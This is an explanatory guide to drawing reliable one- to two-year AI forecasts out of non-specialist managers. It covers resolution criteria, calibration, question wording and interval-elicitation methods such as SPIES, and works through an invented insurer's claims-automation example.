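# Getting Reliable One- to Two-Year AI Forecasts from Managers and Executives

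## What a near-term AI forecast is and why managers are asked for one

A near-term AI forecast gives probabilities for what the state of artificial intelligence will be one or two years from now. It can cover what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost, how many organisations will use them, or what will change as a result. Businesses and governments want such forecasts because many of their commitments run for a year or longer, while AI systems improve from month to month. Most of the people who make those commitments are non-specialist decision-makers, meaning managers, executives and officials who make decisions about AI but neither build nor study it. Forecasting researchers use structured methods to draw out what these people believe, usually as probabilities, and call this elicitation.

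Budgets are the easiest of these commitments to quantify. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at US firms in March 2026. The executives' firms had spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. A small set of firms pulls that average up, while more than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee. Hiring plans also depend on what AI systems will do within the year. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 9% of the chief executives of large US companies surveyed by the consultancy KPMG planned to cut staff in 2026 because of AI, and 55% expected AI to make them hire more. A three-year outsourcing contract for back-office work also depends on AI's progress, because it loses money if software can do the same work for less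 by the second year. An official who drafts a rule on automated decisions has to guess which decisions software will be making when the rule takes effect.

The running example is an invented insurer whose five executives make a forecast about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The executives forecast what share of a fixed sample of 500 routine claims the best agent on sale will handle to the auditor's standard, without human correction, on 31 December 2027. The share is 40% today and turns out to be 78% on that date.

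### Capability, cost, adoption and effect

People who disagree about AI's prospects are often forecasting different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages. First, a capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that developed it. Then organisations build it into products and workflows. Later, its use starts to show in productivity, jobs or security. They point out that an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In US manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but software spreads faster than wiring, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that the lag will be as long for AI. Managers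 also need to treat cost as a separate category, because a system that does a clerk's work at three times the clerk's wage changes very little in a claims department.

Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score the systems. One widely quoted measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation nonprofit METR developed this measure and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks, which are largely in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time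 horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) recounts that it was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

A twelve-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take human professionals twelve hours. METR's professionals came to each task without background, as a new hire would, so the figure does not represent twelve hours of an experienced employee's work. It also does not mean that the agent works unattended for twelve hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is partly an average over tasks the agent can always do and tasks it never can. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks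 of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A manager could make good use of such an agent if someone can tell in advance which tasks belong to which group. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

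How well benchmark scores carry over to a firm's own work is disputed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of benchmark results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR found continued exponential gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weaker results on tasks that take judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, where its researchers found none of the models' evaluations useful. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts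 in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with companies' data on their internal work, and puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Those ratios depend on converting one index to another, so their exact size deserves little weight. The insurer's executives have avoided part of the problem by asking about real claims and a real auditor.

Cost is the price of having AI do a given piece of work, and it changes even when capability does not. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark. The April 2025 model needed about 43 million tokens (the fragments of text that vendors bill for), while the December 2025 model needed about 5 million. The same score became roughly three times cheaper in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally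 fall by five to ten times a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years, a range wide enough to change many business cases.

Adoption is how much organisations use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then widened its question from producing goods and services to any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18%. On the wider question, adoption among the largest firms (250 or more staff) had reached 40.7% by October 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Around the time the question changed, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put US adoption at 78%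 of firms, using a survey that gave executives a list of technologies to tick. A forecast of "AI adoption" that doesn't name its survey is therefore ambiguous, because these measures can differ by about 60 percentage points.

An effect is a change that results from using AI, such as a change in output, jobs, prices or errors. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% reported no change. Two years later, after adoption had roughly doubled on the Bureau's original question, 95.7% reported no change. A forecaster who predicted the adoption figures perfectly and inferred a shift in jobs from them would have been wrong about jobs.

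The insurer's question calls for a capability forecast. The price per claim, the share of incoming claims the company routes to an agent, and the number of claims handlers it employs afterwards are separate questions. An answer of 78% to the capability question would be compatible with almost any number of claims handlers.

### What makes a forecast reliable

A forecast can't be reliable unless someone can check it. "AI will transform claims handling by 2027" will look true to its author whatever happens, so forecasters write resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding the outcome once the date has passed. The insurer's criteria specify the sample, the standard, the product and the day.

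A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score if the measurement it depends on becomes unreliable. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year, giving a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours, a 50% chance that it would be below 24 and an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, and nearly all of Cotra's range from 15 to 40 hours was above that limit. Adding longer tasks helps, but someone then has to decide whether a result on the new tasks settles a question about the old ones.

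Once the outcomes are known, two qualities separate good forecasters from bad ones. The first is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The second is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In an invented example, a company runs twenty AI pilot projects, ten in billing and ten in legal work, and three forecasters give each project a chance of success.

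| | Each billing pilot | Each legal pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 40% |
| Forecaster B | 70% | 10% |
| Forecaster C | 99% | 60% |
| Pilots that succeeded | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Forecaster A gave each of twenty projects a 40% chance of success, and eight succeeded, so A is perfectly calibrated. But A has only stated the average rate. A manager who relies on A and has money for ten pilots has to choose blindly and can expect four successes. Forecaster B is also calibrated, but B's forecasts help show which projects to back, so the same manager funds the billing pilots and gets seven successes.

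C ranks the projects as B does, so C's advice on which ones to fund is just as good. But C's probabilities imply about sixteen successes from the full twenty, twice what the company gets, so any savings promised on that basis would fall short. Forecasters have scoring formulas that reward both good ranking and good calibration in a single number, but no formula makes a small sample reliable. For example, Cotra's outcome may well land above the 80% quantile, which should happen one time in five even for a calibrated forecaster.

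### Whether to ask managers at all

The case for asking managers is that they know things about their own firms that outsiders don't. Yotzov and colleagues argue that nobody, including AI companies and professional forecasters, has the information to predict how AI will affect every part of the economy, because that information is widely dispersed. This is hard to dispute for a single process. For example, whether an AI agent can settle an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen depends on how often photographs are missing, how many versions of the policy are in force, and what the auditor will accept, and no AI laboratory knows these things about the insurer.

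Asking managers for a forecast makes sense only if they have the relevant knowledge. Yotzov and colleagues credit senior executives with "the best line of sight" on AI's effects at their own firms, and note that executives' year-ahead forecasts of their own sales and employment have closely tracked the outcomes. But executives have watched sales and headcount for years, and their skill at forecasting them may not extend to a technology that was different twelve months ago. The respondents were also mostly chief executives and finance chiefs. The people who know about problems such as missing photographs in claims are probably two levels down, running the claims teams, so middle managers seem more likely than the board to have the knowledge a forecast needs.

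The remaining premise, that people act on forecasts they helped to make, is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Yotzov and colleagues don't rely on it, since they collect forecasts to learn about the economy and don't try to influence what the firms do. Sarma and colleagues do observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, but part of their explanation is different. A decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can tell little about whether a given action would change that chance. If they are right, the solution is to ask what would happen under each option being considered, and it matters less who answers.

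One objection to asking managers for AI forecasts is that they may know little about current AI. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. People who use AI so little may well judge next year's agents by last year's chatbots. However, hours of use are a crude measure of knowledge, and experts can also make poor forecasts. Cotra, who follows frontier AI professionally and now works at METR, made a forecast in January that looked too low by March. Managers' lack of frontier knowledge counts against them only to the extent that such knowledge improves forecasts.

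Managers also have reasons to skew their answers. The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 executives for its 2026 report on corporate AI spending. Nearly three-quarters of the chief executives called themselves the main decision-maker on AI, and half believed their jobs depended on it. Their staff can guess which answer the boss wants. The insurer's head of claims has a motive to name a low figure to protect the department, while someone who wants a budget for new software has a motive to name a high one. BCG's figures show that chief executives have a personal stake in AI, but not that this skews anyone's forecast. Central banks ran most of the surveys behind Yotzov and colleagues' data, and an executive gains little by misleading a central bank, but inside a company the boss reads the answers.

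A company can also get forecasts from outsiders. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, take questions about AI, and public platforms pool the estimates of large crowds. Sarma and colleagues report that on well-specified questions, the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts, and that prediction platforms have a strong calibration record over short periods. They add that such a record does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. A two-year question about AI falls somewhere between short-term questions and unprecedented events. Outsiders also haven't seen the insurer's 500 claims. If the company let them read a hundred, with the names removed, the managers' remaining advantage would be whatever they know about the work beyond what is in the files.

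## Writing questions that a non-specialist can answer

A claims manager who knows how often photographs go missing can't use that knowledge to answer a question as vague as "Will AI do our claims work?" At the invented insurer, one executive thinks the question is about next year's software and answers yes. Another thinks it is about redundancies and answers no, though the two may not disagree about anything. Vague answers are just as harmful. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites research in which people put numbers on the word "possible", and the middle half of their answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

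### From a worry to a question

Starting from the decision helps in choosing a threshold for the question. Suppose the insurer has to decide whether to buy claims software for 2028. (These figures are also invented.) It handles 50,000 routine claims a year and would save $20 on each one that an agent settles without correction, so the yearly saving is $1 million times the share of claims settled this way. Licences, integration and checking would cost $600,000 a year. The purchase breaks even at 60%, or 300 of the 500 claims in the sample, so the executives need to estimate the probability that the agent will reach that threshold. If the threshold were 95%, all five would probably answer "unlikely" and still not know whether to buy.

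The executives should also forecast the number of claims, because one threshold isn't enough. If the yearly cost fell by a third, the break-even share would drop to 40%, which the best agent reaches today. A 55% chance of reaching 300 claims also doesn't by itself justify buying, because the agent might miss 300 by a lot or exceed it by only a little.

Each loose word in the original worry then needs a rule.

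| Loose wording | The insurer's rule |
|---|---|
| "AI" | The best agent that any insurer in the country can buy on 31 December 2027, at a published or quoted price. Private trials don't count. |
| "do" | The agent reaches the decision and the payment that the auditor's written standard requires, and no employee corrects it. A claim that the agent passes to an employee counts as a failure. |
| "our claims work" | 500 routine claims that the auditor picked at random from closed files. Vendors don't see them before the test. |
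| "will" | The auditor runs the agents on 31 December 2027 and marks their work in January. |
| Who decides | The auditor, who makes no forecast and has no budget at stake. |

A question about the "best" agent can take too long to resolve. If marking a claim takes 20 minutes, marking all 500 takes about 167 hours for each agent, and the auditor can't do that for every product on the market. A quicker rule is to try six agents on 50 of the claims and run only the leader on the other 450, which takes 250 hours of marking in total. A trial that small may pick the second-best agent, but that is tolerable if the rule is written down before anyone forecasts, since the executives can allow for it.

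Some cases will still be doubtful. Suppose an AI agent asks a policyholder for a missing photograph, gets it and settles the claim. Under the insurer's rules, the agent has handled the claim because no employee stepped in, but it is better to write that down now than to argue about it in January 2028. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the initiative often just names an authoritative data source for a question and otherwise explains how it would judge borderline cases, with its team having the final say.

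A data source can also disappear before the question is settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, includes a question about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, the answer will come from a future round of a named study or from a similar study that an expert panel selects. The insurer likewise needs a backup for its auditor.

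Even with perfect rules for settling the question, sampling error makes the answer an imperfect guide to the decision. If the true share across all the company's routine claims were 60%, a random sample of 500 would usually give between 56% and 64%. A result of 61% settles the question as a yes, but it doesn't prove that the software pays for itself.

Before using a question, someone should try it on a person who didn't write it. In interviews, the US Census Bureau has people answer a draft question, then asks how they arrived at the answer, what a phrase such as "paid employees" means to them, and whether they would have to look something up or consult a colleague. The insurer could do the same with two claims handlers in half an hour.

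### What a manager can know

The insurer's question is about tasks from its own business. Asking about a public benchmark or about adoption inside the firm would also have had advantages.

Benchmark questions are the easiest to settle, because an outside group runs the test and publishes the score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the highest accuracy any AI model will reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that LEAP later added a question on METR's time horizon. But a claims manager has no special knowledge of either measure, and would mostly be repeating newspaper coverage of AI.

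The score would also leave the insurer's question unanswered. Suppose an agent reads 95% of insurance documents correctly on an invented benchmark. If a typical claim has six documents and the agent must read all of them correctly, it can handle about 74% of claims (0.95 to the sixth power). If a fifth of claims also lack something the agent needs, the share falls to 59%, just under the break-even point. This assumes that errors occur at random. If they cluster in badly scanned files, the agent can handle more claims. Either way, calculating that share from the benchmark score requires facts about the insurer's files. In Hong's trial of six models on real work, none met the standard for an employee, which suggests that the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work can be wide even for the models with the best scores.

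Managers know most about adoption, since they've seen the budget and the rollout plan, but adoption questions are also the hardest to word. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that workers may not realise they are using AI when it is built into specialised software, that "use" covers everything from an occasional query to a fully automated process, and that people's idea of what AI is changes as the technology does. Within a single firm, counting something that the firm's systems already record avoids most of these problems. The answer to "Will we be using AI in claims?" is probably already yes. A question with a more definite answer is "What share of the routine claims we receive in the last quarter of 2027 will close without an employee opening the file?"

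The other difficulty with forecasting adoption is that the forecaster may control the outcome. A head of claims who forecasts 20% adoption can make it come true by slowing the rollout. That person can't control how well the best agent on sale handles 500 old claims, which is a good reason for the insurer to pay for the test. The executives still have to guess how fast agents will improve, and a benchmark's history may help them do that, but they know the claims work itself better than any outsider.

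### Parts, conditions and background facts

A hard question is often easier to answer in parts. Suppose the claims team finds that 400 of the 500 files in the sample are complete and 100 have something missing. Today's agent handles 190 of the complete files and 10 of the incomplete ones, which gives the 200 out of 500, or 40%, that the auditor measured. An executive who expects the agent to handle 80% of the complete files and 30% of the incomplete ones by the end of 2027 is forecasting 320 plus 30, or 350 claims, which is 70%. Because the sample is fixed, the number of files of each kind is already known, and only the two success rates need a forecast. People who disagree about the total can also find out which rate they disagree about.

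Decomposition is most likely to go wrong when the parts form a chain. If a claim has five steps and an executive gives the agent a 90% chance at each, multiplying them gives 59%. That is correct only if success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. An agent that has understood the policy will probably also get the payment and the letter right, so the true figure could be close to 90%. Long chains of cautious guesses produce low totals on almost any subject. A sensible precaution is to ask the executive to estimate the total first, then the parts, and then to reconcile the two.

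A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first. For example, the executives might think a vendor may release an agent by June 2027 that can chase customers for missing documents. One of them gives a 70% chance of reaching 300 claims if that happens, a 20% chance if it doesn't, and a 40% chance of the release. Together these imply a 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% chance of reaching 300 claims. If the same executive said 60% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers has to change. Conditional questions also help the company decide what to watch for. Here, a release by June would raise the forecast from 40% to 70%, and no release would lower it to 20%. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees of such questions about AI, and analysed how informative the answer to each would be to a forecaster. Two or three questions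 are enough for a company. If the condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast that depended on it.

A condition can also be one of the company's own choices, but only if that choice affects the outcome. For example, whether the insurer buys the software greatly affects how many claims close without an employee opening the file, but it doesn't affect what the best agent on sale can do.

Most people can't forecast a number without knowing where it stands today, so a good question includes the current value and, where possible, past ones. The insurer's auditor can supply today's 40% and can get last year's figure by running last year's agents on the same files, if they are still on sale. Showing these values can cause anchoring, where respondents start from the number they are given and don't move far enough from it.

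The LEAP question on work hours illustrates how much can depend on a background figure. Respondents saw a starting value of 2%, and the median expert forecast 4% for 2025 and 18% for 2030. A new version of the study behind the 2% put the share for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts had forecast a doubling by 2025, but against the new starting value their forecast implies no growth. Nobody knows what they would have answered if they had seen the newer figure. An expert who expected the share to grow ninefold by 2030 would have said 37%, while one who simply pictured the offices of 2030 would still have said 18%.

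It is better to show respondents the starting value, with its date and margin of error, than to withhold it. Without it, they would use their own figure, which is often out of date. An organiser who worries about anchoring can also ask for one answer before showing the number and another afterwards.

### How much the wording can move an answer

Surveys of AI researchers provide some of the clearest evidence that a question's format affects the forecast, because the organisers randomly assigned people different versions of the same question. Some respondents name the year by which an event will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Others are given fixed years and estimate the chance that it will have happened by each. The answers should agree, because both sets are points on the same probability curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they disagreed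 on every forecasting question in the survey.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same thing in a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked to name the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they average the two.

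The reason for the gap isn't known either. The fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and people may naturally spread their probabilities over whatever dates they see. A fixed date makes sense for the insurer because the software decision has one. But it takes little time to also ask, "By when do you think it's as likely as not that an agent will handle 300 of these claims?" An executive who answers "the middle of 2028" after giving a 65% chance for December 2027 has contradicted themselves and needs to reconsider at least one of the answers.

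An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "tasks" and others about "occupations". The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047, and all occupations by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a difference of 69 years is hard to justify. The wording may not be the only cause. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and Grace and colleagues suggest that this may have changed their view of occupations as a whole. If so, breaking a question into parts can change people's answers, and not necessarily for the better. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the task and occupation answers, which is reasonable for a survey of thousands, but the insurer has only five executives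 and can ask them why their answers differ.

Wording matters just as much when the question is about the present. When the Census Bureau switched to asking about AI use in any business function, measured use jumped immediately, in November 2025, from 10% of firms to 17%, according to Goldschlag. It rose only one more point over the next three months. Someone who had forecast in September 2025 that the figure would still be below 15% at the end of the year would have been wrong even if they had judged firms' actual AI use correctly. Resolution criteria that depend on somebody else's survey should therefore quote its wording and state what happens if the wording changes. The examples in a question matter too. The Census Bureau lists "voice recognition" and "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, so a firm with an automated telephone menu could reasonably tick yes.

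### Percentages, odds and rare events

Wording can greatly change people's estimates of very small risks. For a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

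The format may not explain all of this, because respondents in the follow-up also saw a list of examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Those examples encourage very small answers, just as a scale from 0% to 100% encourages answers of at least 1%. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed. The result also doesn't mean that a manager's 60% would be very different if given as "3 in 5", because people have a better feel for odds close to a coin toss than for risks below one in a thousand.

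One of the insurer's questions concerns a probability below 1%, the chance that an agent makes an error serious enough to bring in the regulator. For probabilities this small, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies instead of percentages with decimals. It also warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because some readers see that 700 is bigger than 500 and conclude that 1 in 700 is the greater risk. Asking "How many of 100,000 claims?" avoids both problems. For ordinary questions a percentage is fine, provided people know how to read it. The form used in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a short key, in which 50% means that the event is as likely as not and 0% means that it will certainly never happen. Such a key may seem too basic for executives, but it stops people from writing 0% when they only doubt that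 the event will happen.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, then forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that these vote shares are not probabilities of each scenario. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

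The size of the error depends on how united the panel will be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error, the expert's best answer is the average share, 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 15% = 22%. So an expert who gives rapid progress only a 10% chance could have given almost exactly the published figure. The share equals the probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right.

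One of the report's authors defended the design in a reply to Bouchard, arguing that nobody can score the question "Will progress be rapid?" in 2030 if people still disagree about what happened, but anyone can count a panel's votes. That is a fair reason to ask about votes, but not to report the answers as something else. By early December the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the report to state that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* confirm that it corrected the announcement too. These corrections cannot establish what question respondents thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted to misreading it, and the institute dropped a different question, on students' use of AI, because too many people had misunderstood it.

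Bouchard's second complaint, which remains unresolved, was that respondents had no option for AI staying roughly where it was. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents may have taken "slow" as the minimum and shifted all their answers upwards. The report's author replied that "best match" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are true, but the second is a further problem for the question, because if respondents disagree about what AI can do today, their answers mix that disagreement with their views about 2030. Measuring how much the scenarios influenced the answers would require giving another group a different set, and the institute says it is building tests of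 wording into LEAP.

The insurer is better placed here because its auditor measures today's share before anyone makes a forecast. But it could easily repeat the confusion between shares and probabilities, since its question involves both. An executive who says "60%" may mean that the agent will handle 60% of the claims, or that there is a 60% chance that it will reach the threshold. The simplest fix is to use percentages only for probabilities and ask for the claims as a count: "What is the chance, in per cent, that the agent will handle at least 300 of the 500?"

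## Turning a manager's belief into a probability distribution

If an executive at the hypothetical insurer gives a 50% chance that an agent will handle at least 300 of the 500 claims, that estimate covers only one threshold. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every number of claims from 0 to 500, so the company can calculate the chance of reaching any threshold, including a new break-even point.

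Few managers could write down a probability distribution unaided, so researchers have designed question formats that need only a few numbers, from which the rest of the distribution can be calculated. Every format must account for overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed.

### Overprecision

A forecaster can be overprecise without being optimistic. An executive who is 90% sure that the best agent will handle between 210 and 230 claims is pessimistic about AI and almost certainly overprecise. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes a student who felt sure of scoring below 60% on an exam but scored 75%, and so was too certain of an estimate that was too low.

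Researchers measure overprecision by collecting many ranges at a stated confidence level and counting how many contain the true answer. If people give 90% ranges, about 90% of the ranges should contain it, but usually far fewer do.

Forecasts about AI show the same problem. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his personal website to give 90% ranges for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about the share of human participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Any reader could have guaranteed a hit by answering "0% to 100%", yet when Carlini (2025) plotted the answers, at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the result. This can be worked out before 2027 by counting, for each possible result, the ranges that include it. The largest count gives the best hit rate the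 group can achieve.

Carlini saw overconfidence throughout the survey, so the result on that question probably wasn't just bad luck. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others put the top of their range for the programming contest below the halfway mark, although Carlini thought an existing OpenAI model could probably already beat half the field in some contests. Carlini suggested that the clearer questions might be ready for grading in 2026, but ranges that barely overlap are a sign of overconfidence even before grading, because they are unlikely to all contain the answer. The respondents were volunteers who read an AI researcher's website, so there is little reason to expect an insurer's executives to give wider ranges without help.

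### Asking for a few numbers

The most direct method is to ask for quantiles. To forecast the number of claims, the executive first gives a low figure that the result has only a 10% chance of falling below, then a high figure that it has only a 10% chance of exceeding, and then a middle figure that it is equally likely to fall above or below. An analyst plots these three points on a graph of cumulative probability, adds a lowest and a highest possible value, and joins the points with straight lines or a smooth curve.

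A quicker method is to ask for both ends of the range at once, as in "Give a range that you are 90% sure contains the answer." *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) compared the two methods by having 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Ranges from the single question contained the true temperature 74% of the time, and so did ranges between separate 5% and 95% quantiles. The quantile ranges were wider on average (33°F against 24°F), partly because a few people gave enormous ranges. The paper also cites an earlier study by Soll and Klayman in which asking about the two ends separately modestly reduced overprecision. Separate questions are worth the few extra seconds, though they don't eliminate overprecision.

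*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-step question that lets respondents choose their own confidence level. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then says how confident they are that the range contains the answer. Judging a finished range seems to be easier than producing one at a set confidence level. In earlier experiments described by Haran and colleagues, people asked for 90% ranges made them too narrow, but other people who judged those same ranges gave them less than a 90% chance of being right.

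Because respondents choose different confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one. Suppose an executive gives a low of 250 claims, a high of 370 and a best guess of 300, with 60% confidence in the range. The simplest conversion to an 80% range multiplies each end's distance from the best guess by 80/60. The distances grow from 50 to 67 below and from 70 to 93 above, which gives a range of 233 to 393. This rule is crude, and if the executive's beliefs follow a bell curve, the correct multiplier is about 1.5 instead of 1.33, so the conversion itself leaves the range somewhat too narrow.

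In three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts on public health and ecology, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% ranges from the four-step question contained the truth 68% of the time. They describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier research. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step question does better than a three-point question with a fixed confidence level, but the estimated advantage ranged from almost nothing to very large. Executives who use the four-step format will probably still give 80% ranges that miss the truth more than one time in five.

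### Spreading probability over the full range

Haran and colleagues' remedy is a format called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). The respondent sees the full range of possible results, divided into bins, and gives each bin a probability. The form requires the probabilities to add up to 100%. For the insurer, ten bins of about 50 claims each would cover everything from 0 to 500.

An analyst can compute a range at any confidence level from these answers. Suppose an executive fills in the bins as follows and leaves the rest at zero.

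| Claims handled | Probability |
|---|---|
| 150–199 | 3% |
| 200–249 | 12% |
| 250–299 | 25% |
| 300–349 | 35% |
| 350–399 | 15% |
| 400–449 | 10% |

To get a 90% range, the analyst starts with the most likely bin, 300–349, and adds neighbouring bins while the total stays at or below 90%. The four bins from 200 to 399 add up to 87%. The missing 3 points come from the next most likely neighbour, 400–449. That bin holds 10%, so the analyst takes three-tenths of its width. The 90% range therefore runs from 200 to about 415 claims.

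Haran and colleagues tested SPIES in three experiments. In the first, in Pittsburgh, each participant used every format. In the second, 116 online participants forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. In the third, 334 people estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected.

| Hit rate of 90% ranges | One direct range | Two quantiles | SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 74% | 74% | 88% |
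| Temperature in Washington | 29% | not tested | 74% |
| Election years | 54% | not tested | 77% |

The improvement comes from how people spread their probability. The midpoints of the SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth, but for the election years the ranges were twice as wide, at 36 years instead of 18.

In the Washington experiment, people gave narrower ranges when the bins were finer. Those who saw ten bins gave some probability to about four of them on average, while those who saw twenty narrower bins used about six and would have needed about eight to cover the same span. An organiser who wants wide ranges from the insurer's executives should therefore use ten bins rather than fifty.

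SPIES may not make people less sure of themselves. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that respondents put some probability in the outer bins only because the form makes them think they should. In two of their experiments, more than 60% of the people who first marked which outcomes were possible then gave probability to outcomes they hadn't marked. To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons asked everyone for a best guess, had only some people fill in the bins, and then asked everyone how likely their guess was to be close.

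Hu and Simmons ran ten experiments, expecting that people would become less confident if they assigned probabilities to bins, or ranges of possible outcomes. Usually the bins raised confidence slightly. In one experiment, football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of being that close at about 60%. Fans who filled in the bins put that chance about four percentage points higher than fans who only made a guess. Hu and Simmons think that people assign most of the probability to outcomes near their first guess, then treat that concentration as confirmation that the guess was right. The participants came from paid online survey platforms and predicted sports results and other people's tastes, so the effect on executives is unknown.

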